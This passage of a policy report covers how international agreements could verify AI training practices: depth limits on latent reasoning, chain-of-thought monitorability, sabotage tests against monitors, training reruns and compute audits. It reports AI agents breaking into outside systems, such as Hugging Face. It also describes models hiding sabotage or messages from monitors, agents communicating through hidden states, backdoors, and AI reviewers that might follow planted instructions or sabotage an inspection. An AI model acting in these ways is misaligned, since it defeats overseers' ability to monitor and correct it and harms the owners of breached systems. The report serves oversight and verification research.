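The result depends heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model that both groups examined, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Redwood Research got 1,954 because it used gates that can do more in one step and searched harder for shortcuts. An agreement that set a limit without specifying the method would invite disputes like those over what counts as an "operation" under American chip rules.

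The ratio between two models' depths varies less with the method of calculation than the depths themselves. Calculated by hand, the depth of the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662, or 2.6 times that of the smallest. The calculator gives 14,856, which is also 2.6 times its figure for the smallest. This supports Redwood's suggestion that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method and shortcuts for both. A treaty could also express its limit as a multiple of a public model's depth.

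Every figure is also an upper bound, because finding the shallowest circuit is mathematically very hard. A developer can prove compliance by producing a valid circuit below the limit, but an inspector who calculates a value above the limit has not proved a violation, because someone might find a shallower circuit. The agreement should therefore require the developer to supply the circuit, and treat the model as over the limit if it doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that, for practical decisions, it may be wise to consider only "natural" or "reasonable" circuits, which would again need expert judgement.

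### Where the measure fails

Redwood's researchers describe several failures of their own definition. In one case, it counts too much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. It does this twice in each of its 61 layers, adding 100 to the depth each time, for a total of 12,200. The rescaling uses no learned weights, so it cannot hide a dangerous plan. Without it, the longest remaining path would be 25 percent shorter.

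Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition. It suggests that a developer could justify an exemption by disclosing how few operations and learned weights such a step uses. Such an exemption would work like the named exemptions in the chemical weapons schedules. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, is harder to classify. Its design also increases its depth, which Redwood considers somewhat concerning, but probably less so than reaching a similar depth by stacking ordinary layers.

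A more serious problem is that a limit on depth can miss systems it should cover. Suppose 1,000 agents, each already capable of long latent reasoning, switch from written messages to exchanging hidden states. They can now do up to 1,000 times as much connected work without readable text, but if they all work at the same time, the longest chain of computation may hardly change. For such cases, Redwood proposes a second measure, the total FLOP that linked models perform without readable text between them. This measure would need its own limit because it grows much faster than depth as ordinary models get larger.

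A developer also has cheaper substitutes for a deep architecture. It can train a model to do several written steps in one forward pass without changing the model's depth. It can also train a deep model in private and distil it into a shallow one. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the shallow model might learn skills it could not have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They want companies to disclose when they distil from deep models. An inspector would have to check the source of the training data as well as the architecture.

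### Astra

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That week the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Tech Brew reported that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and a co-developer of its depth measure, warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would rule out a design with thousands of latent steps, but not a looped one. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times deeper than those models. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling would take three to four years to double depth. Outsiders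 cannot check Pachocki's figure without knowing Astra's design and how OpenAI counted its depth.

Redwood also questions OpenAI's view that Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable overall. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Both explanations remain possible because OpenAI has not released a comparison of two equally capable models with different depths. Pachocki said OpenAI was working to make its models "more verbose in their chain of thought", according to The Deep View.

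The case still shows a weakness in any depth limit. Astra solved the 40-minute mathematics problems in AISI's tests without writing any working, and if Pachocki's figure is right, it did so with at most twice GPT-4's depth. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary scaling would therefore also allow a good deal of hidden reasoning.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", although such monitoring remains OpenAI's main approach. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. An agreement could help prevent such a race, because a company that gives up a cheaper architecture on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't.

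### Testing the model or restricting the design

Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, proposes an outcome rule. Companies would agree to use a new model internally only if it fails, in testing, to carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected. The model is given an ordinary job and a secret harmful task, and a monitor of similar ability watches it. The testers do their best to draw out the model's full ability to deceive. The monitor may use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools for interpreting hidden states. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency rule.

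He argues that latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought are bad mainly because they help a model hide sabotage, so a rule should be based on a direct test of whether a model can do that. People who disagree about the techniques could still accept the test. If rewarding informative reasoning makes models easier to monitor, models trained that way should do well on it. The results would also reflect causes that no list of techniques covers, such as better pre-training. A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem.

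Hubinger acknowledges that the hardest part is deciding how much pressure to put on the model. If the testers apply too little, they may miss an ability the model has. If they train it directly against the monitor for long enough, they may teach it to deceive in ways it would never have learned otherwise. He suggests applying about as much pressure as the model would face in its real training.

Critics prefer an architecture rule mainly because it applies earlier. By the time a model is ready for sabotage tests, the company has spent a great deal of money on it and its staff want to release it. They can argue that the testers pushed too hard or that a small repair has fixed the problem, and going back to the old architecture would mean repeating the training run. A depth limit applies to the plan for a model, before the company spends that money, and leaves less to argue about.

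The critics also say that sabotage tests check only for behaviour the testers thought of, whereas people reading a chain of thought sometimes find problems they were not looking for.

The harm may also appear gradually. Suppose models of the old design can handle 10-minute problems without writing out their reasoning, and that this length grows by 20 percent with each generation. A new design starts at the same length but grows by 50 percent. After one generation the figures are 12 and 15 minutes, a gap that might look like noise. After four they are about 21 and 51 minutes, and by then the company may have built its whole business around the new design.

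The reply is that it is easier to persuade a company to drop an architecture once there is concrete evidence of harm. That is a fair point about voluntary commitments, where someone has to win an argument inside the company. It matters less for a treaty, because members can agree on the limit in advance. The depth limit is then the better first check because an inspector can apply it early and repeat the calculation. It cannot be the only check, because Astra apparently does a lot at a modest depth.

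Hubinger's critics have suggested combining a depth limit with sabotage tests. An agreement could allow models up to the depth of existing ones, require developers to test a smaller version before training a somewhat deeper model, and ban designs with hundreds of latent steps. Every finished model would still face the tests. A company would have less to gain from disputing a test result, because the most dangerous designs would already be banned.

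There is also a legal argument for keeping AI systems open to scrutiny. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal site Lawfare in November 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability. They point to incidents that year in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to or attacked outside computer systems. Sabotage tests before release would not give investigators a record of a model's reasoning during a particular incident. A chain of thought can, though it may be incomplete or misleading.

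### Disclosure without a ban

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) does not call for a limit. It asks companies to do three things:

- Report the range of opaque serial depths across their most capable models, with outside verification.
- Share their evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and let independent experts review the unredacted results and run their own tests.
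- Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that a design is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover both internal prototypes and released models, if they are general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Prototypes are included because a company can abandon one more easily than a finished product. Ideally, companies would also say whether their agents exchange hidden states or share memories made of them, since sharing some stored internal data could allow hidden communication while adding little depth.

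Disclosure gives companies less reason to manipulate a result than a pass mark does, and it would produce the evidence drafters need to choose a limit. In Europe, companies can already send part of this information to the EU's AI Office. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 request by Pachocki and others for monitorability reports into a filing to that office.

Redwood thinks the outside verifiers might not need to see the architecture. They could instead interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements. This protects trade secrets and may work for a company whose engineers are free to speak. It would be much weaker between rival governments, because an engineer in a state-backed laboratory might face prison for contradicting the official figure.

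## Checking which techniques a run used, 2025 to 2026

An inspector who can't count on engineers to speak freely needs other evidence of how a developer trained its model. The inspector can't tell the method from the finished weights, so the evidence has to come from the training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking the computing that a developer declares and making sure it has declared everything. A declared run can break the rules if the developer's account of it is false, or if the account is true but describes a forbidden technique. Most of the tools researchers have built since 2023 test whether the account is true.

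### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The optimiser, architecture and scoring program that the developer says it used | Whether the computers ran this code |
| Training data | What the model could have learned from | Whether the developer used this data, and how it chose the examples |
| Logs | When each job ran, on which chips and for whom | Anything the developer left out |
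| Saved copies of the model | How the weights changed during the run | Which method changed them |
| Reruns of sampled steps | Whether the declared code and data produce the recorded changes | Steps outside the sample, and whether the method is legal |
| Chip activity | Whether the chips were training, answering users or idle | Which training method they ran |
| Staff interviews | Why the developer chose a method, and whether it has secret projects | Whether the witness told the truth |

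An inspector usually needs several of these methods at once. For example, if a developer fine-tunes its model on chains of thought that a reviewer liked, the code shows ordinary fine-tuning and a rerun would match the record perfectly, because the selection took place before training began. To detect the selection, the inspector needs a record of how the developer made its training examples, or an employee who will describe the process.

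Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most readily available option because they need no new technology, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Technical methods could eventually provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them for now.

### From snapshots to reruns

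In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. A verifier then repeats parts of the training to check whether the results match the saved weights.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud extended the idea in 2023 to prove which data went into a model. Training starts from random numbers, which a dishonest developer could choose to suit a false story, so their method makes the developer commit to the source of those numbers in advance. A model also does unusually well for a short time on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test a saved copy of the model on the data that supposedly came immediately before it. If the copy does no better there than on similar material, the developer's account is doubtful. Their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

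Since then, researchers have built versions for particular settings. *OVIG* (2026) covers post-training that a company outsources. *SciCheck* (2026) lets one scientist spot-check another's training run. Treaty drafters have been slower to adopt reruns. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, three include rerunning declared work and four include cryptographic proof of training.

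### One audit, from record to rerun

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with 20 billion weights on about 417 billion tokens. It says it will use Adam, a permitted optimiser, for 100,000 steps, each updating the weights once.

Before the run, the developer gives the inspector a hash of its code, settings, data and random starting numbers. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. The inspector therefore learns no secrets from the hash, but can later use it to confirm that the developer is showing the original files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a training platform that records and signs such hashes itself, so the engineer who submits a job does not write the record. The platform is a small prototype, limited to classification and regression on tables and images.

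During the run, the developer follows the *SciCheck* procedure and divides the training steps into segments, here 1,000 of 100 steps each. For each segment, it saves the weights and the optimiser's running averages at the start, the list of data used, and the weights at the end. It then hashes these records in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Publishing that hash commits the developer to all the records. To prove later that one record was among them, the developer needs to show only about ten other hashes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

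The inspector chooses which segments to check only after the developer has locked the record, using random numbers generated after that point. *SciCheck* suggests taking them from the next entry in a public ledger. If the inspector draws 50 segments and the developer used an undeclared method in a tenth of all segments, the chance that every draw misses it is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 1 in 200. If the developer used the method in only one segment, the inspector has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it.

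After the draw, the developer can delete the other records. This saves a lot of space because each saved copy, with its running averages, takes about 240 gigabytes. *SciCheck* makes its draw after each complete pass through the data. Large language models see most of their data only once, so a treaty would need more frequent draws, perhaps daily.

The inspector then loads the starting copy for each chosen segment, runs the declared code for 100 steps, and calculates

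discrepancy = ‖W_rerun − W_recorded‖ / ‖W_recorded − W_start‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. A result of zero is a perfect match. A result of 1 means that the rerun missed the recorded weights by as much as the weights had moved during the segment. Rerunning 50 segments takes 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about four and a half days on sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

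The rerun must happen somewhere neither side fears theft, so Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both governments trust, though they call this "a tall order". They also describe a final step, compute accounting, in which the inspector adds up the chip-hours used by verified jobs and checks that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A match shows that the declared code and data produced the recorded change in the segments the inspector selected. But someone could design code and data to deceive a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem.

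### When two machines disagree

Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders.

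These differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces a vastly different final model. An inspector therefore can't repeat a whole run on other chips and expect the same weights. Checking short segments largely solves this, because each rerun starts from a saved copy and the differences have only 100 steps to grow. The inspector still has to allow some discrepancy. *OVIG* likewise accepts results that differ between machines, as long as the provider followed the declared procedure.

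An allowance of 1 percent would do little harm when a technique affects every step. If the developer declared Adam but used the variant with the exponent 0.4, one weight could move 2.5 times as far as another when Adam would move both equally. For those two weights, the rerun would miss by about 40 percent of the distance moved, even with the declared step size that fits best, and rounding would be very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

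A technique that affects few examples is much harder to catch. If a developer secretly rewarded the chain of thought in one of every 1,000 episodes, the effect on the weights might be smaller than the allowance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) similarly object that the earlier methods give only probable answers, so they could miss the few data points that can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

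Their company, Gensyn, removed the need for an allowance by making every machine calculate the same way. Its software fixes the order of additions within each sum and when rounding happens. It also computes each random number from the starting seed and the number's position in the sequence, so a laptop and a data centre get the same numbers. Gensyn used the software to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay a step of the pre-training on one ordinary computer and compare every bit of the result. An ordinary computer couldn't replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many auditors to certify different steps.

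That model is tiny by current standards, but larger developers have gone part of the way. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic end to end. This means that the same machine gives the same answer twice, but different machines may still give different answers, so an inspector might need the same kind of chip as the developer. The same paper cites a case in which fixing the order of addition slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by about 20 percent. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company in a race, but it would matter little under an agreement meant to slow training.

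Reinforcement learning is harder to check because a tiny difference in one probability can change a word of the model's response and everything after it. The developer would have to record the responses as well as the data, and the inspector would have to rerun the scoring program on those responses.

### Measuring the chips

Reruns cover only the work a developer declares. To look for other work, inspectors could measure the current that the chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (answering prompts and idling), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods of forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous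 test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Two earlier studies had fitted detectors to labelled examples of training. They reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 percent against one unfamiliar method of disguising training. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness but depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

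His test also used a single chip and a very small model, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to the detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

Such measurements give little information about which technique a run used. Adam and the variant with the exponent 0.4 do almost the same arithmetic and would probably draw almost the same current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which aims to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work, likewise does not address whether the declared work is legal.

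### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research. Eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five to check how known chips are used, and three to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Five of the 28, including public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

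He ranks them informally by cost and benefit, and a few stand out:

- For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- For declared organisations, automated review of code and automated monitoring of what people ask AI models to do.
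- For known chips, a review of training code for new methods, so that a secret project can't use a large monitored data centre to scale up its discoveries.

He worries most about secret data centres, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A hidden project now needs both chips and experts, who might reveal it, but later it might need only the chips.

Scher notes that "ease of classification depends on how restrictions are defined". If an agreement banned all new training, inspectors could get a long way by telling training apart from other work. He thinks most realistic restrictions would be harder to enforce like this. The rules that drafters and researchers have discussed need very different evidence:

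| Rule | Evidence that would settle most cases | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | Chip activity | False alarms and hidden chips |
| No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Number of chips, their speed and the running time | Deciding when several runs count as one |
| No architecture above a set depth | The code that defines the model | Agreeing on how to count |
| Only techniques on a permitted list | Code, confirmed by reruns | Variants of a listed technique |
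| No reward based on the chain of thought | The scoring program, tested with altered transcripts | Selection of examples before training |
| No research that would "significantly increase" capabilities | Research plans, code and expert opinion | Judging the effect in advance |

### Research on eight chips

Reviewing large training runs can't stop someone from inventing a technique on a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations, and for each one he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

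All the experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could complete in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those still needed many chips at once, for example to test a way of dividing a model between them.

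Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failures and any later tests at larger scale, and had no access to innovations that companies keep secret. But he points out that researchers under a limit would use their chips more carefully, so the limit might block even less than his figures suggest.

The case for optimism is that researchers must test their ideas at scale. Scher cites the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who said in 2025 that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. A secret team with eight chips might discover something important but be unable to distinguish it from ideas that fail at larger scale. To find out, it would need a larger run, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

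Barnett's own trend supports this. The computation needed for new innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size may still be hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

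Sales records help, but they have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Having to test at scale makes secret research slower and riskier, but a team could still do a great deal with more than eight chips and fewer than 10,000.

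### An AI system that reads the code

Leading developers produce far more code than human inspectors could read, and much of it is secret. Scher suggests having an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations and report only what is relevant to compliance, such as whether a program contains a new training algorithm.

Such a reviewer could probably settle many questions of fact, including which optimiser a run used, how deep the architecture is, and whether text from the chain of thought reaches a scoring program. That last check might have exposed the accidental leaks at OpenAI and Anthropic before training began. But a reviewer can't supply a definition that the drafters left out. A machine would be no better than an engineer at deciding whether Adam with an exponent of 0.4 is still Adam. Code alone is also poor evidence of a developer's purpose.

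The reviewer could work inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes a version in which a publicly available model in the enclave checks private code against a user's concerns. The user never sees the code but gets a "soft guarantee" that it breaks none of the stated rules. The guarantee is soft because the model can make mistakes.

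People would still have to examine the doubtful cases. If the reviewer screened 10,000 code changes a month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to read 100 harmless pieces of secret code. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "clean rooms" for reading such material, where the computers block copying and screenshots and log everything the reader does. For the most sensitive items, the reader has to come to a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The reader could still remember a useful technique after leaving.

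Someone also has to establish that the reviewer can be trusted, and a recent investigation shows how hard that is. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR used AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000. METR acknowledged in its report that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable. It also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to let it process more text.

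The problem would be worse between rival governments, since neither would trust a reviewer that the other had trained. Scher warns that a reviewer might lack the necessary skill, follow instructions hidden in the material, or try to sabotage the inspection. Each side could run its own reviewer and send any disagreement to human inspectors. Both could also plant violations in the code and measure what share each reviewer finds, though that rate might not hold for kinds of violation they didn't think to plant.

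Inspectors must also make sure that the reviewer saw the code that ran. If the reviewer signs the audit's hash of each program it approves, an inspector could check that the program used in the rerun has the same hash. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a stricter arrangement, in which training can't start until every party has signed the run cryptographically.

### Sorting capabilities work from the rest

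*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a scheme that limits how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable, instead of listing techniques. The company logs every job with its owner, chips, running time, code and data. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them.

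Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities at all, including safety research that does so as a side effect. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. They argue that the exact boundary matters little if a company can't use the exempt computing to make its models much more capable.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition on the same day. They want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies a job, even when those experts disagree about whether the job helps capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would be very hard to evade but would leave the company no exempt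 computing for safety research or for serving customers.

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company describes perhaps 30 projects from the exempt category to the auditor, drawn at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If a tenth of the exempt computing were actually capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

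The totals are also of little use if the company has chips that auditors can't see. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must look for hidden computing as well as check the reported shares, and that most other restrictions also depend on this search. For example, a company could obey a ban on latent reasoning on the chips that auditors can see and ignore it on the others.

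Companies have begun to measure some of this themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would verify such figures with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic scheme too weak against a company that wants to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with added safeguards. In a version posted the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They are not very confident in any single detail.

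If the 6 percent error refers to a company's total computing, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would still be a large cut from the 64 percent at which the company in their example starts. But for a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, or 750 times the eight-chip limit that would have left about half of Barnett's innovations possible. The scheme could therefore slow a company's research as a whole but miss a small team working on a forbidden technique.
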